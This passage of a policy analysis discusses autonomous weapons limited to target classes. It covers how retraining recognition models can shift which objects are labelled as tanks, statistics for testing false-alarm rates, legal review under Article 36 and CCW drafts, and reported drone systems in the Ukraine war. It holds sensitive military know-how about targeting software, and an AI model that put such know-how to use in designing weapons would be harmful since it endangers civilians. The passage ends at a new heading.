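Article 37 refers to inviting "the confidence of an adversary", which is hard to apply when the adversary's weapon identifies targets by itself. Suppose a pattern that means nothing to a human makes a recognition model label a tank as an ambulance. Lawyers could call this camouflage, because no person has been led to trust anything, or feigned protection, because the weapon holds its fire on account of a protected status, as its designers intended. The ambulance label makes no difference if the weapon has only a whitelist, because it would not attack anything it did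 not recognise as a tank. The label matters more for designs that add a list of forbidden targets, since those give the enemy a reason to imitate ambulances.

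## What happens to the target list when the model is retrained?

An army whose drones keep attacking dummy tanks, or missing real ones under welded sheds, will want to retrain its recognition model on pictures of both. Afterwards, the weapon's list of permitted targets may still contain only the word "tank", but the model determines which objects get that label. If the retrained model labels some buses as tanks, the weapon may attack those buses even though the list hasn't changed.

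This is mainly a problem for weapons with cameras, since no amount of retraining can make a radio receiver react to a silent lorry.

### Four ways the list can change

| What changes | Example | Does a fixed list of labels prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The makers add a class | The model learns "armed pickup" | Yes, until someone puts the new label on the list |
| The makers merge or redefine labels | "Armoured vehicle" comes to include pickups with steel plates | No |
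| Someone resets the threshold | The weapon accepts scores above 60% instead of 80% | No, unless the rule covers thresholds too |
| The learned boundary moves | Some buses now score above 80% for "tank" | No |

A fixed target list protects best when retraining adds a new class. If the makers train the model to recognise armed pickups as a separate class, the weapon does not attack anything with that label until someone adds it to the list. Dropping a class is riskier and easy to overlook. If the makers delete "tractor", perhaps because they have too few pictures, a closed-set model has to give tractors one of the remaining labels, which may be on the target list.

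A class's definition usually starts to change with the people who label the training pictures, who follow instructions about what each class includes. Suppose "armoured vehicle" originally meant tanks and troop carriers, but enemy soldiers start welding steel plates to pickups and the makers extend the instructions to cover them. The model learns that an armoured vehicle can look like a pickup, and because the plates are hard to see from above, it may also label ordinary pickups as armoured vehicles.

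A clerical change can have the same result. Recognition software often stores classes as numbers, so a list meant to permit attacks on tanks may in practice permit attacks on "class 3". If a new release numbers the classes differently, the same list may permit attacks on something else.

The false-alarm rate can change after retraining even if the threshold stays at 80%, because the new model may score objects differently. Suppose the old model gave 1% of civilian vehicles a score above 80% for "tank", and the new model gives 3% of them a score that high. At the same threshold, the weapon would now classify three times as many civilian vehicles as tanks.

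The learned boundary separates the objects that the model labels "tank" from everything else. Nobody writes it down, and any retraining can move it, even if the makers only add pictures of real tanks. For example, an object might score 70% for "tank" and 30% for "tractor", which is too low a "tank" score for the weapon to attack. The makers then double the number of tank pictures in the training set without adding any tractors. If the model's scores reflect the proportions in its training pictures, the odds in favour of "tank" also double, from 7:3 to 14:3, so the score for "tank" rises to 82% and the weapon attacks. Engineers know how to correct for such an imbalance if they notice it.

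### Fewer mistakes, but different ones

In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Milani Fard and colleagues at Google used "prediction churn" to mean the share of cases on which the old and new versions of a model disagree. Churn includes mistakes that the new version corrects. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues focused on the harmful changes, defining a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that are negative flips.

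Suppose the makers of a weapon test both versions of its model on the same 10,000 images:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,710 | 90 |
| Old model wrong | 140 | 60 |

The number of errors has fallen from 200 to 150, so the makers can truthfully report a quarter fewer. But 90 of the 150 errors are new, and they may be concentrated on one kind of object. Suppose 400 of the images show ambulances, and the old model mistook 4 of them for armoured vehicles. If the new model repeats those 4 mistakes, and 32 of its 90 new errors are of the same kind, the error rate for ambulances rises from 1% to 9%, while the overall error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%.

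Retraining can change the label a model gives to an object. The change endangers civilians when a civilian object gets a label on the target list, so a test report should count these cases separately. Many other changes are less serious. If the new model labels a T-72 as a T-64, the mistake makes no difference under a list that permits attacks on all tanks. If it labels a tank as a lorry, the weapon fails to attack a permitted target.

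Yan and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same photographs, varying only the random numbers from which training starts. Each version correctly classified 78.3% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but the two versions differed on 10.4% of the images. Yan and colleagues estimated that replacing one version with the other would cause negative flips, in which the new model misclassifies an image the old one got right, on about 5.2% of the images. When they replaced AlexNet, an early network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152, about 3% of the images were still negative flips.

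A model that separates only a few classes of vehicle, and is right 98% of the time, should have fewer flips than these. Continuing to train the old model, instead of starting again, should also reduce flips. But nobody can assume that a small change in the training pictures will have a small effect on the results, because in this experiment the results changed even though the pictures didn't.

A closer parallel to war is software that detects malicious phone apps, since attackers keep changing their methods and developers have to keep retraining it. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates the problem by comparing two updates that have the same net effect on accuracy. One causes negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, in 1 case out of 10 and the other in 3 out of 10, a difference that accuracy alone would not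 reveal. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies similar losses in document search when an independently trained system replaces the old one, as would happen if an army changed its software supplier.

### How much testing each release needs

Suppose a state requires a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Testers show the model n different civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes. If its true rate were 0.1%, the chance of this clean result would be 0.999ⁿ. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the testers need enough trials to bring the chance down to 5%:

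0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

They therefore need about 3,000 trials without an error. If the model makes one error, they need about 4,700 trials in total, and if it makes two, about 6,300.

Models that meet the limit will often fail this test. A model with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. Its makers would need a larger test that allows for a few errors.

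The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from a video of one parked bus provide little more evidence than a single trial, because a model that gets one frame right will probably get the others right too.

A test that produces no false alarms for civilian vehicles in general may be nearly worthless for a rare type. If the test covers 3,000 vehicles but only 30 are ambulances, the testers can conclude only that the false-alarm rate for ambulances is below about 10%. To show that the rate is below 0.1% for each of ten types of vehicle, they need about 30,000 trials in total. If the makers release a new model every two weeks and the testers start afresh each time, they need about 780,000 trials a year.

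Frequent releases also make it more likely that a bad model will pass by luck. A model with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake. If all 26 releases in a year were that bad, the chance that at least one passed would be 74%.

### Sound and unsound shortcuts

Some changes need no new test for false alarms. If the makers raise the threshold of an otherwise unchanged model, or remove a label from the list, the weapon will accept only objects it would have accepted before, so its false-alarm rate can't rise. However, it will miss more real targets, and a weapon with one warhead may then fly on and encounter more civilian vehicles.

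Testers can also reuse their pictures, which saves money because collecting and labelling 30,000 pictures costs far more than running a new model on them. But developers who know which pictures a release failed on can adjust the next release until it passes, without making it any better at recognising other vehicles. A separate team should therefore keep the pictures secret from the developers and regularly add new ones.

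The most useful shortcut is to examine only the objects that the old and new models classify differently. Suppose earlier tests showed that the old model mistakes fewer than 0.1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. The testers run both models on footage of 100,000 civilian vehicles and find 40 that only the new model accepts as tanks. Those 40 add 0.04 percentage points, so the new model's error rate should be below about 0.14% even if it corrected none of the old mistakes. If the footage also included military vehicles, people would have to inspect the newly accepted objects to see which were civilian, but this is far less work than labelling everything. The method works only if the old model's measured error rate also holds where the footage was filmed.

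Simulations are good for finding failures, but a clean result is weak evidence about a real road unless someone has checked that the simulation matches it. At the expert group's last session in Geneva, states disagreed about how much to rely on simulations. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate wanted simulations that realistically reproduce the circumstances of use. The British delegate proposed requiring simulations only "when necessary", since other tests might be enough.

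As the ambulance example shows, better overall accuracy is not a reason to skip testing. Testing only the newly added class is not enough either, because retraining can change which objects the model assigns to all the other classes.

### How often Ukraine's models change

The published figures from Ukraine describe the training data much better than the model updates. Ukraine's Defence Ministry reports that uncrewed systems at the front produce more than 50,000 video streams a month and that new training data arrives daily, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* These figures show how fast the archive grows but not how often new models are released, since a team can add pictures every day and release a new model only once every few months.

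The same article describes Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches video for enemy equipment. The ministry said in 2025 that Avengers could identify about 70% of the equipment and detect an object in 2.2 seconds. The 70% is a detection rate, so it can't be used to work out how often Avengers mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

Companies are also getting access to the data. In 2026 the ministry opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where companies can train and test military models. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, who said in May that partners could train their models on real data from the war. He had just met the head of Palantir, an American company that supplies data-analysis software to armed forces. In June, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company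 Enabled Intelligence was set to train models for drone swarms on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage. These announcements are evidence of what officials and companies plan to do, but not of how often new models reach the front.

None of these accounts gives the interval between updates. Releases every few weeks are plausible, because UNITED24 Media reports that technologies in Ukraine can go from an idea to real-world testing within weeks. The ministry's Iron Range testing ground also carried out more than 550 tests in its first year, but these covered manufacturers' new developments in general, so they don't show how often anyone retrains a recognition model. A fortnightly release is therefore an assumption, but it is useful for working out what a rule would require.

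Drones near the front presumably film many military vehicles and few school buses, since most civilians have left. If the makers keep adding this footage to the training set without balancing it, the share of tanks will grow, and the retrained model may give tractors higher scores for "tank". The weapon could then work better at the front but be more dangerous to civilians in the towns behind it.

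### The rules on changed weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The word "new" is hard to apply to software updates, because few people would call every update a new weapon.

Ukraine, Russia and Britain are parties to the protocol, but the United States and Türkiye are not. However, Ukraine's delegate told the expert group in Geneva that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures and some parties have none.

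The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires testers to evaluate a weapon again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, to confirm that it still has its safety features and works as intended. This requirement applies more directly to retraining than Article 36 does. But the directive doesn't set a maximum false-alarm rate or a number of trials, so the value of a retest depends on the officials who design it.

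The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems covers changes in two places. Under one of them, paragraph III.7.C, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters unless a person intervenes. This is aimed at weapons that learn during use. It does not cover a fortnightly update, because engineers make that change.

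The paragraph leaves a gap even for weapons that learn in flight. A target list is clearly a mission parameter, but a state could argue that the model's learned boundary between "tank" and "tractor" is not. A weapon could then change that boundary during a mission without changing its list. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record at the end of the September session that the corresponding paragraph permits autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised.

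Paragraph IV.2 is the one that applies to ordinary retraining. Under it, states "should" review modifications that have "a significant impact on their target identification, selection, and engagement functions" or on the weapon's anticipated effects. The draft presents this review as an addition to states' legal obligations.

By January 2026, a few participants in the talks were worried about continuous updates to AI systems, according to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. They wanted the text to specify that modifications must lead to new training and technical support. Others found the wording weak, objecting to the word "significantly" in III.7.C and to treating reviews and tests as recommendations. In March, the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked states to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" in its *Box IV* (2026)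 statement.

In September delegations debated how large a change should trigger a review. Some wanted to drop the paragraph on modified weapons or merge it with another. Ukraine, which has one of the strongest reasons to want fast updates, defended it as an important safeguard against misuse. Britain proposed the term "material impact" because legal reviewers are more familiar with materiality. The next day the chair said he now used "material" throughout the draft because words like "substantially" were ambiguous, according to another United Nations transcript.

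The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, but the report does not bind states. In November, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). Türkiye stated that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data. If other states take the same view, outsiders will have little chance to check whether a model should still be approved after retraining.

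### Is a fortnightly update "significant"?

IV.2 refers to the impact on target identification. On that reading, the update in the earlier example was clearly significant, because the rate at which the model mistook ambulances for armoured vehicles rose ninefold. The update may look minor if significance means the amount of software that changes, since the model was retrained on only a few thousand extra pictures. Measured by average accuracy, it was a modest improvement. Nobody could have known that the update was significant for target identification before testing it.

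This makes significance an awkward trigger for review, because a state needs most of the test results to decide whether a review is necessary. It would be safer to presume that every retrained model is significantly different until tests show otherwise. "Material" is arguably a better word than "significant", because lawyers generally call a fact material if it could change a decision, and a ninefold rise in errors on ambulances could do that.

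The tests should compare each release with the version that lawyers last reviewed, as well as with the previous release. If the false-alarm rate starts at 0.1% and each fortnightly update adds 0.05 percentage points, no single update looks alarming, but the rate reaches 1.4% after a year.

Commanders can reasonably object that reviews take time. If the current model can't recognise disguised tanks, soldiers may die during the review. Delay can also harm civilians, for instance if the current model is known to mistake tractors for tanks and the update corrects this. These are strong objections to a full legal review every fortnight, but weaker ones to retesting, which testers can largely automate once they have the pictures.

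A state could reconcile the two by having its lawyers approve a narrow kind of update in advance. Each update would have to leave the list and the class definitions unchanged and pass tests that the lawyers had accepted. Engineers could then clear routine updates in days. An update that added a class, widened a definition or failed a test would go back to the lawyers. IV.2 is vague enough to permit this arrangement, but it would also permit a state to declare all its updates insignificant.

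### Approving what each label means

The simplest remedy is to have a named person approve the definition of each class as well as the list of labels. The definition of "armoured vehicle" might include tanks and tracked troop carriers but exclude pickups, even those with steel plates. The approver should also look at training pictures of borderline vehicles, because the model learns from the pictures, not the written definition. Approval should also cover the complete set of classes, so that nobody can delete "tractor" without the approver's agreement.

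Having a person approve each class's definition and example pictures takes little effort and works well when classes are added, merged or redefined. It also gives investigators someone to question after a wrong strike. But it can't stop retraining from changing which objects the model assigns to each class. The model may start labelling buses as tanks even though the definition and the pictures of pickups are correct.

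### Protected objects that every release must pass

To detect such a movement, testers can keep a set of pictures of ambulances, buses, tractors and other civilian objects, and reject any release that makes more than a chosen number of mistakes on them. After every known mistake, they would add a picture of the object involved. They would never remove a picture, so that old errors couldn't return unnoticed.

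The pictures also need to come from many places and conditions, since error rates change with the surroundings. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". Even a good set provides no direct evidence about a type of vehicle that nobody thought to include, and 300 pictures of ambulances are too few to detect a rise in their false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.2%.

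Makers can improve their chances of passing by training the new model to keep the old one's correct answers. Yan and colleagues did this with focal distillation, which penalises the new model for departing from the old one's output, with extra weight on pictures that the old model classified correctly. In one test, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% with almost no change in the overall error rate. Combining the outputs of many networks cut the rate to 1.7%, but a small drone might not have the computing power to run the combined model, which was about fifteen times as large as a single network.

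Simpler methods may increase negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. When Yan and colleagues gave more weight to the pictures the old model had got right, negative flips fell slightly on ImageNet but rose from 7.8% to 11.1% on a collection of plant and animal photographs.

More recent work addresses adding classes. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method that preserves the margin by which the old model scored the right answer above the others for its existing classes. The method significantly reduced negative flips on two standard image collections, though it requires an additional reference model and careful tuning. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises another approach, which starts from a strict cap on negative flips that can be zero. The approach's developers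 then relax the cap into one of several training goals, so the training aims for a low flip rate but doesn't guarantee it.

### A second check that nobody retrains

Makers can get a firmer guarantee by adding a second check that they don't change when they retrain the model. The weapon attacks only if both the retrained model and the second check accept the object. The check could be an older version of the model, or a simple test of an object's size and heat like the one in the BONUS munition.

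In the area with 5 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, an old model that accepts 1% of civilian vehicles would accept 2 on average. If a bad update raised the new model's false-alarm rate to 5%, the new model alone would accept an average of 10. With the old model as a veto, the weapon would still accept no more than 2 on average, because it can never attack an object that the old model rejects. The same limit holds for every later release, so testers need to establish it only once for each kind of surroundings.

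Whether the limit holds depends on how the software combines the old and new models' answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes systems that choose between the old and new predictions case by case, or merge them. Either design could let the new model overrule the old one, which would remove the limit. The paper's own method is closer to a veto, because it keeps a single model's answers and can only replace them with a refusal to answer.

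The unchanged check also prevents the weapon from attacking any real target that the check rejects. If the old model serves as the check and disguises have cut its detection rate to 45%, the weapon's rate can't rise above 45% however good the new model is, even though finding disguised tanks was probably the reason for retraining. A check on size and heat would block fewer real tanks, because a tank covered by a metal shed is still much larger than a car. But it would also let through more civilian vehicles, such as bulldozers.

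Makers would have to loosen or replace the check when the enemy's equipment changed. Replacing the check removes the old guarantee, so a state should treat this as a modification that requires a full review, even if the state clears routine updates to the main model within days.

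## What has the war in Ukraine shown about such limits?

Russia and Ukraine both fly attack drones whose software can recognise objects on video. A person still picks the individual target for most of the Ukrainian drones, so they don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Russian V2U probably does. Most of what drones now attack is something other than tanks and radars, so neither army has had much reason to confine the software to those targets.

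### Who picks the target on a Ukrainian drone?

In the usual sequence, as Frontliner's *AI soldier* describes it, a soldier in a bunker far from the front selects a target on a tablet and decides whether to attack it. When the drone comes within range of Russian jammers, its software locks on to that target and keeps steering even if the radio link fails. Legally and technically, this resembles a crew firing a homing missile at a radar they have chosen.

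In some drones the software also proposes targets. The German newspaper Bild studied strike videos from Ukraine's Azov corps filmed near Pokrovsk. According to an account on benborges.xyz (2025), green boxes mark potential targets, purple boxes mark objects the software has recognised, and the target turns red once the operator approves the attack with the cursor. The videos are good evidence of how the display works, although units choose which strikes to publish.

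The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that units use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision, and that a human operator makes the final decision on targets. The ministry wants to equip every front-line drone with this technology. Its software searches for "enemy equipment and personnel", and one of its training collections has 5 million labelled frames that include infantry as well as tanks, artillery and air-defence systems. Ukrainian developers can therefore already train a model to find people as well as military equipment.

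The Fourth Law, a leading Ukrainian drone maker, showed its drone to reporters for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). The head of its test team listed the target classes as vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The first class is a problem because "vehicle" also covers family cars. In the test, a pilot selected an old car on a dirt road, the software locked on, and the drone flew the rest of the way by itself. Because the pilot chose the target, the test doesn't show whether the software would have picked the car.

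The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that the technology can also be used to choose a target autonomously. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American research institute CSIS, lists automatic targeting as the third of five steps in his company's plan. The company hopes that combining the first three steps will mean a pilot only needs to launch the drone and mark a point on the map.

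CSIS also describes ZIR, a kit that fits many kinds of strike drone. Its makers trained it on publicly available data to identify infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery, air-defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. Recognising civilian cars can help a drone avoid attacking them, but CSIS lists cars among the "target types". The makers are working towards a drone that finds and attacks targets inside a set zone without any contact with a pilot. One setting would then determine whether the drone attacks the cars it identifies.

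Claims that Ukrainian drones have already chosen their own targets rest mainly on statements by people in the industry. The earliest well-known case is the Saker Scout, which entered service in 2023. Its makers said it recognised 64 types of Russian military object and had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. That would be a long whitelist of military equipment, but nobody outside the company has published a test of it.

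The other claim involves no list of equipment. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, dates the attack to about two years earlier. It reports that people then flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a lorry. If his account is right, only the choice of area protected civilians.

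His team had to send more drones to find out what the first ones had hit, and such hits are generally hard to confirm. NORDA Dynamics, which makes software that locks on to a target chosen by the pilot, had sold more than 15,000 units by 2024 but named only three tanks as definitely destroyed. One of its managers explained that jamming around valuable targets often prevented visual confirmation, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Mistakes are therefore hard to detect under jamming, the same condition that makes autonomy attractive.

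### Russia's Lancet and V2U

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition that has destroyed many Ukrainian guns and vehicles. Its operator picks the target. From 2023 a version called the Lancet-3 could also lock on to an object by its image, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The function was unreliable at first. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Other footage shows hits on artillery and rocket launchers. One video can't establish an error rate, but this one shows that a strike can go wrong even when a person has chosen the right target, if the software loses track of it.

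Ukraine's military intelligence published details of Russia's V2U drone in June 2025, including the claim that it searches for and selects targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated this account cautiously because it came from one side in the war. The Institute for the Study of War described what was probably the same drone, flying in groups of two to six with differently coloured wings. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, and no operator had to authorise the final strike.

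CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* went further, concluding that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Its best evidence comes from intercepted V2U drones, in which Ukrainian specialists found no parts for an operator's control link but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. Without a control link, an operator can't approve a strike after launch. People could still have chosen a fixed target before launch, so CSIS also relies on reports that the drones picked targets in flight.

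The V2U's permitted targets are much less certain. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* reports that it looks for matches with stored pictures of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. That would be close to a target-class limit. Calibre Defence thinks such software could easily recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers. Yet CSIS writes that Russia has kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties, and the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) mentions attacks on groups of people, including at markets. The OECD's text is a machine-written summary of news reports, so it is weak evidence of any particular attack. If the attacks happened, the list may have been wider than reported, or the model may have mistaken something at a market for a military vehicle. Investigators would need the software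 from a captured drone to determine which explanation is right.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reports that people appear to set the route and general target area for drones of this kind, and the software then identifies objects and selects the point of impact. Limiting the software to armoured vehicles and radars should have prevented a strike there, unless the software misidentified something.

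| System | Classes reported | Who picks the object | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saker Scout | 64 types of military object | Usually a person; makers claim some autonomous attacks | Makers' statements |
| The Fourth Law's drone | Vehicles, light armour, tanks, flying objects | Pilot | Demonstration to reporters |
| ZIR | Infantry, cars, minivans, lorries, military equipment | Pilot; autonomy planned | Study based on interviews |
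| Lancet-3 | Unclear; has hit artillery and rocket launchers | Operator | Combat footage |
| V2U | Tanks, artillery, rocket launchers, air defences | Probably software | Captured drones; Ukrainian intelligence |

### The raid on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones that it had smuggled near the bases in lorries. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed around 10 of them.

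Reports after the raid said that developers had trained recognition software on Soviet-era bombers at a museum in Poltava so that drones could aim for the weak points of the same types in Russia. Specific aircraft types are about as narrow as a target class can be. The SBU said that operators controlled the drones remotely and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. Their warheads went off automatically at the designated target.

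People therefore chose the bases, the types of aircraft and, for every drone that kept its signal, the individual bomber. The drones that lost contact are harder to classify. If "designated" meant a particular parked aircraft, the software only completed an attack that a person had chosen. If it meant any bomber of the right type, those drones were autonomous weapons limited to a class of target.

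Either way, the conditions were unusually easy. A strategic bomber is huge, has few civilian lookalikes and stands in the open on a military airfield, where satellites can photograph it beforehand. The raid is good evidence that a weapon limited to a narrow class of targets can be militarily valuable, but it reveals little about how a tanks-only weapon would behave above a busy road.

The day after the raid, the Institute for the Study of War suggested that both armies might start by using AI drones against certain types of target, such as armour and aircraft. These are the easiest classes to recognise and the ones that supporters of a limit would allow. But by then, Russian infantry were increasingly attacking without armour.

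### From armoured columns to motorcycles

In 2022 Russian forces attacked in columns of tanks and troop carriers. By 2025 they made many of their assaults on motorcycles, in buggies and civilian cars, or on foot in groups of two or three. Drones could spot a tank long before it reached the front, while a motorcycle crossed the exposed ground faster and was far cheaper to replace.

Many of the vehicles that supply Ukrainian forces are also ordinary pickups and vans, which a list of armour and radars would leave out. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War quoted a Ukrainian serviceman who said Russian forces were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, forcing soldiers to carry supplies on foot.

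People have become the main target. Drones cause 70% to 80% of battlefield casualties, according to Kirichenko (2025). Livingstone (2026) reports that Ukraine measures success partly by Russian casualties per square kilometre. Fedorov, as defence minister, gave a figure of 156 for the Donetsk region and a goal of more than 200, which Ukraine can't reach by destroying empty vehicles. He thought further Russian advances would become impossible at that level.

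Ukrainian official figures give a rough idea of what drones hit. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2026 that drones had made about 820,000 video-confirmed hits during 2025. These included about 240,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded (29%), 62,000 light vehicles (8%) and 29,000 pieces of heavy equipment (4%). Other targets, including drones, accounted for the rest.

These numbers come from one side in the war, whose units have a reason to overcount because they earn points towards new equipment for hits they can prove. The proportions could be quite wrong without changing the overall picture. A list of armour and radars would be even narrower than "heavy equipment", which presumably includes towed guns and rocket launchers.

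### What would the limit cost?

A target-class limit of this kind restricts only what the weapon may select by itself, so a pilot can still choose a motorcycle and let the software steer the drone into it. The military disadvantage of the limit therefore depends on how often a pilot is able to make that choice.

Take 100 targets in the proportions of the Ukrainian figures, counting only people and ground vehicles: 72 people, 19 light vehicles and 9 pieces of heavy equipment. Suppose that pilots can choose any target while they have a video link, and that without one the drone may attack only heavy equipment:

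| Share of targets for which a pilot has a link | Targets the army can attack | Targets the limit puts out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 |
| 80% | 82 | 18 |
| 30% | 36 | 64 |

The limit does not make autonomous weapons less useful when their links to operators are reliable. When the links are poor, it rules out most targets, but the military loss is smaller than the number of excluded targets would imply, because allowed targets such as tanks and rocket launchers are worth more to an army than excluded ones such as motorcycles.

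On the table's figures, adding every light vehicle to the list would raise the share of targets it covers from 9% to only 28%, at great risk to civilian drivers. The other 72% are people, whom the ICRC would never allow an autonomous weapon to target. A commander who wanted software to replace the pilot for most attacks would therefore have to ask for permission to attack people.

### Can pilots still choose?

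The war gives good reasons to think that armies could accept this limit and still fight effectively. Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, out of nearly 2 million, so people must have steered almost all of the others to their targets. Even in 2026, the ministry describes systems in which an operator chooses the target.

Most of the gain from AI comes after a pilot has chosen the target, so it doesn't require software to decide what to attack. According to CSIS, autonomous steering raises the success rate of a strike from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%, so an army may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The pilot can lock on from outside the range of a small jammer, which typically protects a radius of 200 to 300 metres.

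Fibre-optic drones are another way to keep a person in control. They unroll a thin cable as they fly, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. The Institute for the Study of War reports that both armies turned to these drones while recognition software was still immature, and that the drones are simple enough to make in large numbers. But the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

The opposing argument is that jamming often begins long before the target is in view. CSIS describes Russian equipment that disrupts signals over wide areas, and hills or buildings can also block a link. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that small drones' cameras could not recognise targets from 500 metres. CSIS gives an average range of 1 kilometre, so performance probably varied greatly between products. If the pilot loses the picture before the target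 is recognisable, the steering software cannot lock on to it.

The official count of hits is also inconclusive, since it leaves out attacks that failed because the pilot lost contact. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10% to 15% of the time. Jamming is only one cause of failure; others include weather, moving targets and pilots' mistakes.

The pressure to add targets to the list is likely to be greatest in the rear. Konyk (2026) reports in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* that the ministry has put AI into mid-range drones that attack Russian supplies more than 50 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press (2026) adds that these drones switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach and search the video for military equipment. If the software, rather than a pilot,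 chooses which lorry to hit, a list without lorries would defeat the drones' purpose.

Civilian traffic is heavier away from the front, where an army has most reason to add lorries to the list, so false alarms would do the most harm there.

A shortage of soldiers, like jamming, gives armies a reason to give drones more autonomy. Livingstone reports that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. If every drone needs a person to choose its target, the number of operators limits the number of attacks. Automatic steering helps because new operators can learn to use it in a day or less, but one person can still examine only a limited number of targets at once.

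On present evidence, the military disadvantage of the limit looks acceptable near the front, where pilots and fibre-optic drones can attack most people and light vehicles. The disadvantage would be much greater for drones that hunt supply vehicles far behind the front. Better control links would reduce it, and more powerful jammers would increase it.

### Ukraine's rule is about who decides

Ukrainian officials defend their use of AI by pointing to the human operator's role. In LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026), Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, called AI an asymmetric answer to Russia's larger numbers. The title comes from his centre's position that the question is not how to reach 100% autonomy. He has also denied that Ukraine is building fully autonomous weapons, according to Euromaidan Press. Zelensky, however, has warned the UN that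 AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

The Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media writes that the ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target. But it adds that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, and CSIS found that Ukrainian law did not define them. Without a definition, a unit could argue that marking an area on a map is enough human choice. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told UNITED24 Media that there was a clear need for clarity.

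Some critics doubt that a person's approval means much. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, called the human-in-the-loop argument "nonsensical" because operators face constant pressure to defer to a faster machine. A speaker in Radio Svoboda's October 2026 report lends support to his worry by praising AI for drawing a box around a target a kilometre away that the person may not see. Someone who approves such a box early is trusting the software's label. Still, the operator may get a better view as the drone approaches, and Hoskins's argument isn't evidence of how often people defer. To measure that, armies would have to record how often operators reject a proposed target and how often they are right to do so.

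In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026), a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, fears a different failure, in which the advantages of autonomy lead militaries to abandon human decisions altogether, including judgements about proportionate force and nearby civilians. She thinks it is plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on a battlefield within a few years. Hoskins is also pessimistic about restraint because he thinks a country fighting for its existence will use whatever it has.

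A target-class limit would matter most if they are right. Ukraine's stated rule restricts who decides, while the classes in its software range from tanks to infantry. If a unit under pressure skipped the operator's approval, nothing else in the rule would guard against attacks on people or ordinary vehicles. A list of permitted classes could, but only if the makers had built it into the drone before the unit lost its link.

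## Are all tanks and military radars lawful targets?

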